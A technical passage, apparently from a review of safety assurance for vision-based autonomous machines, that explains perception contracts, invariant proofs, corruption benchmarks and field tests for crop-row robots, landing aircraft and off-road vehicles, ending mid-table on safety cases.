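A single wrong turn does little harm if the next estimates are better. If the same error persists, the robot drifts until its distance from the centre cancels the error in s. This happens 35 cm from the centre at 1 m per second, and 7 cm from the centre at 0.2 m per second. The tolerable error therefore depends on the speed and the controller as well as the network.

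Hsieh and colleagues define two outcomes as unsafe. The robot hits the corn if it is more than 0.38 m from the centre, which is half the row spacing of 0.76 m. The network becomes highly inaccurate if the heading exceeds 30 degrees, and the robot may then be unable to recover. The first limit treats the robot as a point, whereas the planting robot that ran CropFollow++ would touch the stalks at about 0.15 m from the centre.

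### Invariants

Nobody can check every path a robot might take, so the proof uses an invariant, which is a set of states that includes every starting state and excludes every unsafe one. From any state in the set, one pass through the loop leads to a state that is also in the set. The robot therefore always stays in the set and never reaches an unsafe state.

Engineers first prove an invariant for a robot with perfect perception, then determine which wrong estimates would still preserve it. For the farm robot, Hsieh and colleagues require that the size of s never increases between steps. With their constants, this is almost the same as requiring the robot to turn in the right direction. If s is 10 degrees, the estimate can be nearly 10 degrees too low before the controller turns the wrong way, but if s is 1 degree, an error of little more than 1 degree is enough to cause this.

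### The largest safe set of estimates

To use such limits in a proof, the researchers replace the camera and network with an approximate abstraction. This is a function that takes the robot's true state and returns a set of possible estimates. They construct it as follows:

1. Divide the states into cells. For the farm robot, the grid covers distances up to 0.228 m and headings up to 30 degrees on either side, with 5 × 5, 10 × 10 or 20 × 20 cells.
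2. In each cell, run the network on labelled images and fit a linear regression from the true values to the estimates. The regression gives the centre of the set, which includes any systematic bias.
3. Use an optimisation program to find the estimate closest to that centre that would break the invariant. The set is a ball around the centre with a radius just below this distance.

Suppose the network tends to underestimate headings by 2 degrees, and a robot on the centre line points 10 degrees to the left. The set is then centred at 8 degrees, and the nearest harmful estimate is close to 0, so the radius is about 8 degrees. One radius has to suit every state in the cell, so the state with the least tolerance determines it.

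The ball's radius depends on the safety requirement but not on how widely the network's estimates scatter. Any estimate inside the ball is therefore safe, but the real network may often produce estimates outside it.

CBMC, a verification tool for C programs, also checks the controller's code, with the abstraction in place of the camera and network. It verifies that the invariant holds after the step for every estimate in the set. This catches differences between the mathematical controller and the code. For example, the formula for s divides by the speed, but the code uses another function to avoid division by zero.

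### Agreement with the real network

The proof applies to the real robot only while the network's estimates stay inside the sets. To measure how often they do, Hsieh and colleagues used simulated images from five fields, three with corn at different growth stages and two with tobacco. They sampled positions, headings and fields uniformly and collected at least 300 test images per cell. The measured agreement p̂ is the share of these images whose estimate falls inside the set.

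A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far p̂ can exceed the true agreement p. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)),

where N is the number of images. For 90 per cent confidence, δ is 0.1 and ln(1/δ) is 2.303. Dividing by 600 gives 0.00384, whose square root is 0.062. If 285 of 300 estimates fall inside the set, the measured agreement is 95 per cent and the true agreement is at least 88.8 per cent.

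This confidence applies to each cell separately. For 90 per cent confidence in all 400 cells of the finest grid at once, the margin would have to be 0.118. Reducing the margin to 0.01 in a single cell would take about 11,500 images.

At 20 estimates per second, 90 per cent agreement still leaves about two per second outside the set. The proof does not cover these estimates, though many are harmless because the ball contains only some of the safe estimates.

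Agreement rose as the grid became finer, since a smaller cell is less likely to contain a state with very little tolerance. It also rose with finer grids in a parallel study of a lane-following road vehicle, exceeding 90 per cent in several cells of the finest grid. Agreement in that study was higher when the test images showed only two-lane roads than when they showed roads with two, four and six lanes. A narrower operational design domain thus makes it easier for a network to stay within its limits.

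### Why agreement collapses near the row centre

For both machines, agreement was lowest at the edge of the grid where the machine is far from the centre and points outwards, which is dangerous, and around the desired path, where it is safest.

The second result follows from the invariant. When s is 0, any turn increases it, so only a perfect estimate is acceptable and the radius of the set is 0. With the farm robot's constants, s is 0 at headings within 1.3 degrees of the row's direction. On the 5 × 5 grid, each cell spans 12 degrees of heading, so every cell in the middle row contains such states. On the 20 × 20 grid, each cell spans 3 degrees, and the affected band is narrower.

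Hsieh and colleagues consider this a minor problem because a centred and aligned robot is in no danger. However, the proof only works if every step preserves the invariant, and a robot that follows its row well spends most of its time in these cells.

The lane-keeping study solved the problem with a relaxed invariant. It combines distance and heading into one error measure, which can rise and fall freely as long as it stays at or below 1.27, so small errors near the centre no longer count as violations. The cells with low agreement around the centre disappeared, while those in the dangerous corners remained. The published farm-robot results use only the strict invariant.

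### Contracts learned from examples

A ball is a poor shape for a set of safe errors because an error's direction matters as well as its size. If a robot is left of the centre, an estimate that makes it turn too far left is dangerous, while an equally large error in the other direction may only return it to the centre faster. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, therefore learn contracts with more flexible shapes. A contract is a logical condition on the true and estimated values such that, whenever they meet it, the controller's response provably preserves the invariant.

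Their program, Perceptor, alternates between a learner and a checker:

1. Run the network on labelled images and mark each pair of true and estimated values as safe or unsafe.
2. Fit a decision tree that separates the safe pairs from the unsafe ones without error. Each branch compares a sum or difference of the values with a threshold.
3. Ask an optimisation program for any pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant.
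4. If there is one, add it to the data as an unsafe example and fit a new tree. If there is none, the tree is the contract.

One contract for the road vehicle applies when the vehicle is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the lane centre and pointing slightly back towards it. If the errors in distance and heading add up to less than 0.163, the contract requires only that the estimated heading be less than 0.132 radians (7.6 degrees) too far to the right. An error in that direction would steer the vehicle away from the lane centre. In this case, the contract sets no separate limit on heading errors to the left.

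For the farm robot, Astorga and colleagues used a speed of 0.2 m per second and a relaxed invariant based on

V = √((3y + 0.75θ)² + (2θ)²).

V may change freely up to 1 but may not rise when it is above 1. Every state with V at or below 1 lies within 0.36 m of the centre and 29 degrees of the row's direction, just inside the two safety limits. A 0.36 m limit would be far too loose for the planting robot. Keeping that robot within 0.15 m would require lowering the limit on V to about 0.42, and some of the estimates now counted as safe would then be unsafe.

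The training data consisted of 7,733 pairs from simulated fields, divided into 25 regions by distance and heading. The researchers call 14 of these regions safe because every estimate by the network there preserved the invariant. In the other 11, at least one estimate would have broken it. Perceptor searched for contracts in both kinds of region, using either the two errors alone or all four true and estimated values. The researchers then tested the contracts on 400 simulated 10-second runs, each with more than 200 pairs.

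| Values used | Regions | Contracts found | Average time per region | Test pairs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two errors | safe | 14 of 14 | 4.6 s | 100% |
| two errors | unsafe | 4 of 11 | 257 s | 83.33% |
| all four | safe | 14 of 14 | 3.4 s | 100% |
| all four | unsafe | 11 of 11 | 1,110 s | 99.49% |

The difference in the unsafe regions shows that a fixed error limit is often not enough and that the contract has to account for the robot's position and heading.

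A contract for an unsafe region correctly accepts safe estimates and rejects unsafe ones, but it does not make the robot safe there, because the network still produces unsafe estimates. The 99.49 per cent figure measures how well the contracts separate safe estimates from unsafe ones, not how often the robot stayed in its row. Neighbouring frames in a run are very similar, so the 80,000 or more test pairs carry less information than the same number of independent pairs would.

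Astorga and colleagues compared the two methods on the road vehicle. Approximate abstractions took about 5 seconds per region, and contracts took over 90. In regions with some unsafe estimates, the abstractions included 51 per cent of the safe training pairs on average, and the contracts included all of them.

The contracts also have a small gap in their proofs. The optimisation program approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returns a counterexample that the contract already excludes. A second solver, Z3, identifies these false counterexamples. If every counterexample is false, the researchers accept the contract, although they acknowledge that this is not a strict proof.

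### A proved controller and a tested network

A larger gap is that researchers only test whether the network meets its contract, whereas their proof about the controller is formal. For the farm robot, they ran these tests on simulated images. In both studies, they acknowledge that compliance cannot be proved.

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) explains why the verifiers from VNN-COMP cannot prove that a network satisfies a perception contract. They check a relation between a network's input and its output, but a perception contract relates the output to the robot's true position, which is not an input to the network. A proof would need an exact description of every image the camera could record from that position.

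Hsieh (2023) argues in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* for proving as much as possible and testing the rest. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels can take about 10^362,000 different values, and nobody can specify which of them show a lane. But if the camera and network are treated as one component, its output is just a distance and an angle, whose correct values are clear. That component can then be tested against its contract, while established methods prove the rest of the system safe.

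Hsieh also points out that serious failures are too rare for testing alone to establish safety. By one estimate, a self-driving car would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to show that it causes no more deaths than human drivers do. A contract makes each test more informative because an engineer can check every frame against it instead of waiting for a collision.

This argument is strong for the controller, since the proof covers rare combinations of distance, heading and estimate that a test might never produce. It is weaker for the network, because a long gap in the row or a leaf over the lens is also rare, and a contract tested without such images provides no evidence about them. In the 2022 farm-robot study, the environment varied only across the five fields, so the study did not include haze, dust or low sun.

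Hsieh and colleagues note that real images could replace the simulated ones at a higher cost. Each image would need accurate labels for heading and distance. A robot spends most of its time near the row centre, so ordinary field recordings would contain few images from the outer cells, where errors are most dangerous. An engineer would have to place the robot in those cells on purpose to collect enough images.

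Mitra and colleagues describe another method that allows for occasional errors. It uses test images to estimate how often the network returns each wrong value in each state, then calculates the probability that the robot eventually becomes unsafe. The usual model treats the error at each step as a new random draw that depends only on the current state. If 5 per cent of estimates are bad, this model gives 20 bad ones in a row a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. But a robot moving at 1 m per second passes a 1 m gap in 20 steps, and the gap could make all 20 estimates bad.

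*Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) designs an estimator for landing aircraft around the geometry of the camera and runway, which gives it certified error bounds rather than relying on tests alone. This depends on a target of known shape, as does Santa Cruz and Shoukry's later work on road signs. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the statistical approach but builds the uncertainty into the model. Its method calculates a safety guarantee and measures how far that guarantee applies to the real system.

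### Contracts as runtime monitors

A contract can also be used to monitor the machine as it operates. Checking one pair of values takes about 0.003 seconds, well within the 0.05 seconds between steps. Astorga and colleagues argue that checking the contract reveals more than checking whether the machine is still in a safe position. In one example, a car on a three-lane road detected only two lanes and estimated that it was in the left one. At low speed the resulting steering still preserved the invariant, but at higher speed it would not have. The contract covers the whole range of speeds, so the estimate violated it even when the car was driving slowly.

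The check requires the robot's true position, which an instrumented test track can supply. A robot working under the canopy has no independent measurement of its position, so this kind of monitoring suits trials better than normal work.

Mitra and colleagues mention two ways around the problem. The first applies the contract in reverse to find all the true states that could have produced a given estimate. If a contract allows heading errors of up to 4 degrees, an estimate of 27 degrees means the true heading may be as high as 31 degrees, and the robot should slow down or correct its course. This method works only while the network satisfies the contract, so it would not detect that the robot was following the neighbouring row. The second derives rules that use only the sequence of estimates, which the robot always has.

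### Searching for safe light and weather

The farm robot studies fix the environmental conditions and identify which errors are safe. Later work on aircraft and drones also searches for the conditions under which the system is safe. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a wide range of conditions and learns a contract that covers most of the network's estimates. It then computes every position the aircraft could reach if the estimates followed the contract. If any are unsafe, the method removes conditions in which the network performs badly, divides the starting positions into smaller sets, and tries again.

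The program was tested on a simulated landing system that uses a network to locate points on the runway and calculates the aircraft's position from them. The test varied the sun angle and the ambient brightness, which ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale. After 12 rounds, the program had removed much of the brightness range below 0.6 and above 1.15. It had also removed an area of nearly normal brightness, because glare hid the runway points at certain sun angles. At the same angles but in dimmer ambient light, the system worked because the sun provided enough extra light. An engineer who tested brightness and sun angle separately could have missed both effects.

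All 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions stayed within the safety limits, while 8 of 10 under the removed conditions exceeded them. In a second study, a simulated drone flew through gates in varying fog and light. All 20 flights under the accepted conditions succeeded, and 19 of 20 under other conditions failed.

These tests matter because the contracts covered only 92.4 per cent of the network's estimates for the landing system and 72.4 per cent for the drone, and a strict proof would require covering all of them. One of the 30 safe landings left the region that the program had computed as reachable.

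*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the requirement from staying within limits to returning to the intended path. It uses a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a machine is from its target and must keep decreasing until the machine is close to that target.

A simplified example shows how this limits the perception error. Suppose an aircraft is x metres to one side of its path and moves back at a speed equal to its estimated offset x̂. If V = x²/2, then V changes at the rate −x·x̂. When the estimate is wrong by less than 3 m, x̂ has the same sign as x whenever the aircraft is more than 3 m from the path, so V falls. The aircraft is therefore guaranteed to come within 3 m of the path, but not to get any closer. Accepting a target region also avoids the problem at the row centre, where the strict invariant allowed no error.

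The full method works in a similar way for an aircraft's position and orientation, with a target region based on a position error of 3.6 m:

1. Learn a contract from images taken under the current range of conditions.
2. Divide the states into small blocks and use CROWN to compute an upper bound on the rate of change of V in each block, for every estimate the contract allows.
3. If the bound is negative everywhere outside the target region, accept the conditions.
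4. Otherwise, narrow the conditions and learn a new contract.

CROWN's task is much easier here than in image verification because its inputs are a few positions, angles and estimates instead of hundreds of thousands of pixels.

Li, Ji and colleagues applied the method to simulated images with varying brightness and sun angle, and to Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying brightness and snow. The method found conditions for a stable landing in both cases. Here too, the stability proof assumes that every estimate satisfies the contract, but the sampling step guarantees this only for a chosen share of estimates.

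In Hsieh's study of drones that keep formation by comparing camera images, the median relative error of the position estimates hardly changed until fog became dense, but the error at the 75th percentile rose noticeably earlier. A manufacturer who tracked only a network's average error could therefore miss the start of a dangerous loss of accuracy.

Mitra and colleagues list farm robots among the earlier uses of perception contracts, and landing and formation flight among the more recent ones. The search for safe conditions would suit a crop-row robot because it needs sample images but no formula for how a condition changes the picture. A simulator can remove plants from a row, so gap length could be one of the conditions, along with sun angle and growth stage. The search would produce a draft of the robot's operational design domain, which could include the longest gap it can cross at a given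 speed. The draft would hold only if the images in use followed the same distribution as the samples, a limitation Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge for their own contracts. Simulated corn may differ from real corn in ways that affect the network.

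## Tests on degraded images and observations from the field

Engineers can also degrade ordinary photographs and count how many a network still labels correctly. These tests work with any network and any damage that a program can imitate, including frost and splashes on the lens, which nobody can describe with a formula simple enough to use in a proof. Observations of machines working outdoors add evidence from real weather, but they cover far fewer cases.

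### Corruption benchmarks

A corruption benchmark is a set of test images that a program has damaged in standard ways at graded severities. Most follow a design that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. Their CIFAR-10-C benchmark applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, to CIFAR-10 images at five severities. The networks normally train on clean images only, so the benchmark measures how well they perform on unfamiliar damage.

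The simplest result is the loss of accuracy relative to clean images. To compare networks, researchers often divide a network's errors by those of a reference network. If E₁ to E₅ are its error rates under one corruption at the five severities, and R₁ to R₅ are those of the reference, the corruption error is

CE = 100 × (E₁ + … + E₅) / (R₁ + … + R₅).

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages this over all corruptions. A relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it compares how much accuracy the networks lose.

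A wrong label on a corrupted image disproves robustness for every perturbation set that contains that image, although the error matters in practice only if a person could still recognise the scene. A correct label proves much less, because a network that passes at fog severities 2 and 3 may fail in between. For example, the classifier that Paterson and colleagues tested failed on a truck in thin haze but recognised it in denser haze.

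If a network labels n independent images without error, its error rate on images from that source is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For 1,622 images the limit is 0.18 per cent, which would allow up to about 200 wrong outputs per hour from a camera running at 30 frames per second.

### Mango, rice and other crops

In *From Code to Field*, de Andrade, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) applied 19 corruptions, each at five severities, to 4,000 photographs of mango leaves that were healthy or had one of seven kinds of disease or pest damage. They compared four standard networks with LCNN, a small network designed for this task. The table shows some of their F1 scores, averaged over the five severities. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cases found with the share of reports that are correct.

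| Corruption | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG-16 | Xception | LCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Spatter (splashes on the lens) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Brightness | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Fog | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Contrast | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
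| Error on clean images | 28.9% | 31.9% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| mCE (ResNet-101 = 100) | 105.3 | 100 | 63.4 | 94.5 | 48.9 |

LCNN has the lowest mCE and the best F1 score for 14 of the 19 corruptions, but the published ratios imply that it mislabels about 62 per cent of foggy images, compared with about 35 per cent for VGG-16. A grower in a foggy valley who chose by mCE would therefore get the network that is less accurate in fog.

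The relative measure also changes the ranking. LCNN scores 134.7, worse than ResNet-101's 100, even though LCNN makes fewer errors under most corruptions. ResNet-101 mislabels almost a third of the clean images, so it has less accuracy to lose.

De Andrade and colleagues suggest that small, specialised networks may suit farm devices better than large ones. Their evidence is thin, because they trained one network of each design and ran no statistical tests. The two ResNets did so badly on clean images that their training, rather than their size, may be at fault. LCNN's accuracy on clean images is 99.5 per cent in these tests but 97 per cent on held-out photographs, so the test images seem to include the training images, and scores on new leaves would probably be lower.

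In *Neuro-symbolic AI for rice disease diagnosis with calibrated attention and rule-aware explanations*, Singh, Singh and Dhelim (2026) used photographs taken in rice fields, with natural clutter and varying light. They removed near-duplicates so that the same picture could not appear in both training and test data. Their classifier correctly identified 95.13 per cent of 1,622 clean test images.

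| Corruption | Strongest setting | Accuracy, mean of five severities | Accuracy at strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 11-pixel kernel | 57.52% | 32.13% |
| Brightness | +100 grey levels | 75.48% | 47.72% |
| Noise | standard deviation of 35 grey levels | 83.57% | – |
| Contrast | × 1.7 | 88.31% | 77.09% |
| Rotation | 35° | 89.02% | – |
| Compression | JPEG quality 15 | 91.81% | 86.15% |

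The strongest brightness setting is about four times the change from a passing cloud, but the classifier also performed poorly under milder changes. It averaged 82 per cent over the four weaker brightness settings, from +20 to +80 grey levels, and 64 per cent with blur kernels of 3 to 9 pixels. The brightness test only made images lighter, so it provides no evidence about deep shade. Singh and colleagues trained the network with very mild variations in brightness and none in blur to expose its weaknesses. Stronger variations in training would probably help.

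Other crop networks have different weaknesses. *AgroVisNet* (2026) presents a classifier for diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd that tolerates blur and compression well. Its accuracy is 99.57 per cent on clean images but falls to about 24 per cent under the strongest brightening and 23 per cent under the strongest darkening. The paper attributes this to the training photographs, which were all taken under controlled lighting. Under noise, accuracy is 97 per cent at severity 2, 67 per cent at severity 3 and 20 per cent at severity 5, so a test that stopped at severity 2 would have made the network look robust to noise. In *AgriSense* (2026), one network was less tolerant of blur, and a blur radius of 2 pixels reduced its accuracy to 36.91 per cent on 9,828 plant images.

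### Certified networks on corrupted images

Randomized smoothing lets researchers compare certificates and corruption tests directly, because the same vote yields both a label and a certified radius. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured the average certified radius of smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, counting the radius as 0 wherever the label was wrong. Under fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast changes, the average fell by up to 54 per cent between clean images and severity 5. It fell much less under noise, pixelation and compression.

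To check that this result was not specific to the benchmark, the team added simple wave patterns of equal L2 length to the images. Broad waves, which lighten and darken large areas, reduced the average radius to below 0.3 with all three training methods. Fine ripples reduced it much less, probably because pixel noise hides fine detail during training, so the network learns to rely on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and glare alter.

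Sun and colleagues conclude that smoothed classifiers are not ready for real-world use. They found that other robust networks, which lack certificates, stayed accurate on the same corrupted images, so the images were not too difficult to classify. Training can remove part of the weakness. When the team trained with images altered across a wide range of wave patterns, the certified radius on several CIFAR-10 benchmarks was 18.3 per cent larger on average than with other training methods.

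*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) compares several existing training methods on the same benchmark. The table shows their average results over all corruptions and severities.

| Training method | Average certified radius | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.343 | 64.4% |
| Consistency | 0.444 | 65.6% |
| MACER | 0.409 | 68.8% |
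| SmoothAdv | 0.447 | 63.7% |

SmoothAdv, which trains on noisy images that an attack has altered further, gives an average certified radius 30 per cent larger than training on noise alone does. It labels slightly fewer corrupted images correctly, though, so a manufacturer who chose it for its certificates would gain no accuracy in bad weather. Both radius and accuracy decline steadily as the corruption gets worse. With training on noise alone, the average radius falls from 0.392 at severity 1 to 0.298 at severity 5, and accuracy falls from 68.6 to 59.6 per cent.

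A network can also do well in tests and have no certificate. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared training methods for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 2/255. A network trained on attacked images labelled 88.67 per cent of clean images correctly, and strong attacks failed to change the label on 72.41 per cent of all test images. But the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. With a sample of only ten, the share of certifiable images could be as high as a quarter, but that is still far below 72 per cent.

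For a network trained with MTL-IBP, the verifier certified 64.41 per cent of the test images and attacks failed on 67.69 per cent, leaving only about 3 per cent in doubt. This network classified 78.82 per cent of clean images correctly, ten points fewer than the network without certificates. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence that a network is fragile, especially if its developers did not train it for certification.

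These attacks, like the certificates, are limited to changes of up to two grey levels. Mao and colleagues also report that certified training may improve performance on images unlike the training data. The weakness that Sun and colleagues found in fog therefore does not necessarily affect every certified network, because smoothing, unlike interval-based training, trains the network on heavy noise.

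### What artificial damage leaves out

*Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) contrasts two common collections of leaf images. PlantVillage contains laboratory photographs, while PlantDoc contains internet photographs that show several leaves, often both healthy and diseased, against cluttered backgrounds, in varying light and with visible compression. A program that corrupts laboratory photographs can reproduce the varying light and compression, but it cannot easily add the other leaves because it keeps the original plant, viewpoint and background.

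Natural differences can do more harm than the standard corruptions. The soybean weed detector tested by Prabhakar and colleagues did very badly on unaltered images of cotton. But the strongest corruptions may be harsher than anything a sprayer encounters on most days. De Andrade and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their corrupted images with field images, so their scores cannot be converted into error rates for an orchard.

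Corruption tests still help developers compare versions of a network and decide which conditions to photograph. For example, if a classifier fails under moderate brightening, its developer has good reason to collect labelled images at midday before paying for images in fog.

### Terrain in unfamiliar weather

In *OT-Drive*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested off-road networks on real images with combinations of weather, time of day and road type that did not occur in training. The test scenes came from ORFD, which has about 12,000 images from 30 scenes, and ORAD-3D, the collection by Min and colleagues. The networks label each pixel as passable or impassable, and their score is the percentage overlap between the predicted and true areas, averaged over the two classes.

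| Network | ORFD, familiar | ORFD, unfamiliar | ORAD-3D, familiar | ORAD-3D, unfamiliar | Trained on ORFD, tested on unfamiliar ORAD-3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF-Net | 92.25 | 68.42 | 88.29 | 85.83 | 72.85 |
| M2F2-Net | 91.31 | 69.01 | 89.60 | 86.67 | 75.80 |
| ROD | 93.73 | 88.81 | 77.29 | 69.42 | 75.65 |
| OT-Drive | 95.42 | 95.16 | 90.93 | 89.89 | 89.79 |

OFF-Net and M2F2-Net do well in familiar ORFD scenes but lose more than 22 points in unfamiliar ones. ROD uses only the camera image, while the other networks also use the slope of the ground, derived from lidar. According to Zhao and colleagues, the older networks that use lidar do well at night but poorly on snow, and ROD does the reverse.

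OT-Drive estimates the weather, time of day and road type separately, then combines the estimates into a description of the scene. This description guides how the network merges the image with the ground slope. If the network has learned about snowy days and clear nights, it can combine the two for a snowy night. This seems to work, since OT-Drive loses only 0.26 points on ORFD and 1.04 on ORAD-3D.

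The unfamiliar part of ORFD contains only two scenes, with about 700 images, and the unfamiliar part of ORAD-3D contains four, with 1,900. Images from the same scene look alike, so these results depend heavily on which scenes the team set aside. The rankings also change between datasets. In unfamiliar scenes, ROD is the best of the older networks on ORFD and the worst on ORAD-3D. OT-Drive also relies on a fixed list of conditions, which Zhao and colleagues name as a limitation. The weather categories in ORAD-3D are sun, rain, fog and snow, so a dusty field fits none of them.

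ORAD-3D contains little data on some off-road conditions. Min and colleagues recorded it from the roof of a passenger car along 145 stretches of about 100 m each. Mud accounts for 1,170 frames, or 2 per cent, and a passenger car cannot enter deep ruts. They tested the three older networks on finer classes, such as puddles and rocks, and the overlap scores ranged from 62.4 to 70.3 per cent. OFF-Net reaches 87.9 per cent on ORAD-3D when it only has to separate passable from impassable ground, but 62.4 per cent with the finer classes. A network that scores well on passable ground may therefore still fail to recognise rocks on it.

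### Dust, grass and rough ground

Lidar does not depend on daylight, but dust reflects its pulses. *Autoware in Construction* (Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues, 2026) describes tests with a large dump truck whose driving software was written for public roads. One pulse from the truck's lidar can produce several echoes. If the sensor keeps the strongest echo, a dense dust cloud nearby looks like a solid object. If it keeps the most distant one, it often records the ground or an object behind the dust.

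The team removes the remaining dust in stages:

1. For each lidar separately, mark the points with very weak echoes. The limits differ because the sensors measure strength on different scales.
2. Combine the points from all lidars and separate the ground from everything above it.
3. Delete the marked points that are not part of the ground, and look for objects among the rest.

Deleting the weak points before the second stage would leave too few to find the ground. In one test, traffic cones and a mannequin behind a dust cloud gave strong echoes and remained visible. Dark or wet objects reflect less light, so the filter might delete them along with the dust.

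Rough ground caused a separate problem because the original software identifies the ground by limits on slope and height. With one set of limits it treated bumps as obstacles, and with another it treated small rocks as ground. A newer method did better in the example shown, but Otsuki and colleagues give no error rates for either problem. Their report supports the claim that software made for roads fails in dust and on rough ground, but it doesn't show how often the repairs fail.

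Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, give counts. Their two-wheeled robot rode a forest trail in Zurich between early April and late May, using cameras to recognise the trail and lidar to measure its shape. They analysed the main cause of failure in 67 runs:

| Main cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Robot left the trail, through poor control or a trail area drawn too wide | 23 |
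| Wheels slipped on dry gravel | 20 |
| Robot hit a root, thin trunk or other narrow object | 14 |
| Vegetation distorted the map of the ground | 10 |

The vegetation failures occurred because the map records the greatest height in each cell, so tall grass that the robot could have moved through appeared as a wall. A certificate for the lidar network's output would not have prevented them, because they came from treating everything tall as solid, not from errors in measuring distance.

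The vegetation also changed during those weeks, and the team had to record new images and retrain the network once. Retraining required little labelling because most of the network stayed fixed. The overlap score was 82.6 per cent with 20 labelled images of the trail, compared with 90.0 per cent with 28,763 images. The network occasionally detected a false fork in the trail for one or two frames, but nobody had to intervene.

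### Alarms before a failure

If tests cannot cover every condition, a machine needs a warning when it enters one it cannot handle. Jenelten and colleagues compute a confidence score for each pixel by having part of the network try to reproduce the image features it receives. It reproduces unfamiliar features poorly, so those pixels get low scores. During fast turns indoors, the camera swung away from the track and the labels became unreliable. The map stayed consistent when the robot gave less weight to low-confidence pixels, but deteriorated otherwise.

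Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, built an alarm that predicts when a person watching the robot would judge it unsafe to continue, whether or not the vision network has made a mistake. To label the training data, three people watched recordings of 163 human interventions and marked when the robot's path first became dangerous, which was often well before the operator took over.

The alarm scores each camera image twice a second. It expresses the score as a number z of typical deviations above normal driving at that site, then keeps a running total:

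C = max(0, previous C + z − 3).

This method sounds the alarm when a danger builds up, but not for a brief spike. Suppose the alarm threshold is C = 8. A single image with z = 9 raises C from 0 to 6, and two normal images with z = 0 bring it back to 0. But if z stays at 5, C rises by 2 per image and reaches 8 after two seconds.

At five new sites, the alarm detected 85 of 142 dangerous events, compared with 26 for the best of nine other methods. In 64 cases it gave more than two seconds' warning before the human intervened. Results varied between sites, from 4 of 13 events at one to 40 of 50 at another, where the robot drove into visible bushes and trunks. At three sites a person steered, and the alarm received the path that the robot later took. A robot in normal use would have only a planned path. The two sites where the robot drove autonomously are better evidence, and the alarm detected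 44 of 61 events there.

Kang and Seo set the alarm for at most ten false alarms per hour, and it produced about 32 in 3.4 hours of normal driving. This rate would be tolerable where danger is frequent, as in these tests, but at that rate a crop-row robot working ten hours a day would stop unnecessarily about a hundred times a day. The alarm also missed 40 per cent of the events, and at the sites with human steering a more sensitive setting mostly added false alarms. The alarm can reduce accidents, but a manufacturer cannot rely on it to catch whatever a certificate does not cover.

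### Assumptions that fail outdoors

Each entry in the table is an assumption that the condition on the left can break. The columns cover proofs over sets of images, certificates from random sampling, error rates from labelled field images, and safety analysis in simulation.

| Outdoor condition | Proofs | Random sampling | Labelled field images | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on the lens | A formula or a faithful generator describes the drops | Random noise produces images like those through a wet lens | Calibration images include wet lenses | Test images include drops on the lens |
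| Patchy dust | Haze has the same density along every line of sight | One number describes the added haze | Images arrive in no particular order | A few numbers describe the conditions |
| Low sun and saturation | Pixel values can rise without limit | Successive brightness changes add up | Calibration covers the same hours and sun angles | The tested sun angles include those at work |
| Wind-moved leaves | The hidden area fits inside the permitted patch | Pixel noise covers leaves in new positions | Wind is similar during calibration and work | Errors at successive steps are independent |
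| Mud | Any dirt on the lens fits inside the permitted patch | Dirt changes the image by less than the certified radius | The lens stays as clean as during calibration | The wheels turn the robot as commanded |
| New growth stage | New images lie close to the certified ones | Radii measured on earlier plants apply to later ones | New plants resemble the labelled ones | Tests include the current growth stage |
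| Dense clutter | Every object or pixel has one correct label | The label that wins the vote is correct | Annotators can identify the true label | The network follows the robot's own row |

Not every method depends on every assumption in its column. Patch certificates tolerate any content inside the patch, for example, and only the probabilistic safety models treat errors as independent. A manufacturer can also make some assumptions hold by changing the machine or its instructions. A wiper or an air jet can keep the lens clean, and a rule against working in the last hour before sunset avoids the lowest evening sun.

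Plant growth cannot be avoided in this way. It affects all four kinds of guarantee, and both the crop-row networks and the trail robot needed images from the new growth stage. Wheel slip is easier to overlook because it has nothing to do with vision. The proofs for crop-row robots assume that a correct command produces the intended turn, but wheel slip ended 20 of the 67 runs on the forest trail.

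## How the evidence enters a safety case for a farm machine

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The manufacturer starts with that claim, divides it into smaller ones, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. For a robot that drives between crop rows, one claim might be that it stops before hitting a person. That claim depends on further claims that the camera system detects the person in time, the controller triggers a stop, and the brakes hold on wet soil.

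The kinds of evidence described so far support different claims.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What the manufacturer must still show |
|---|---|---|
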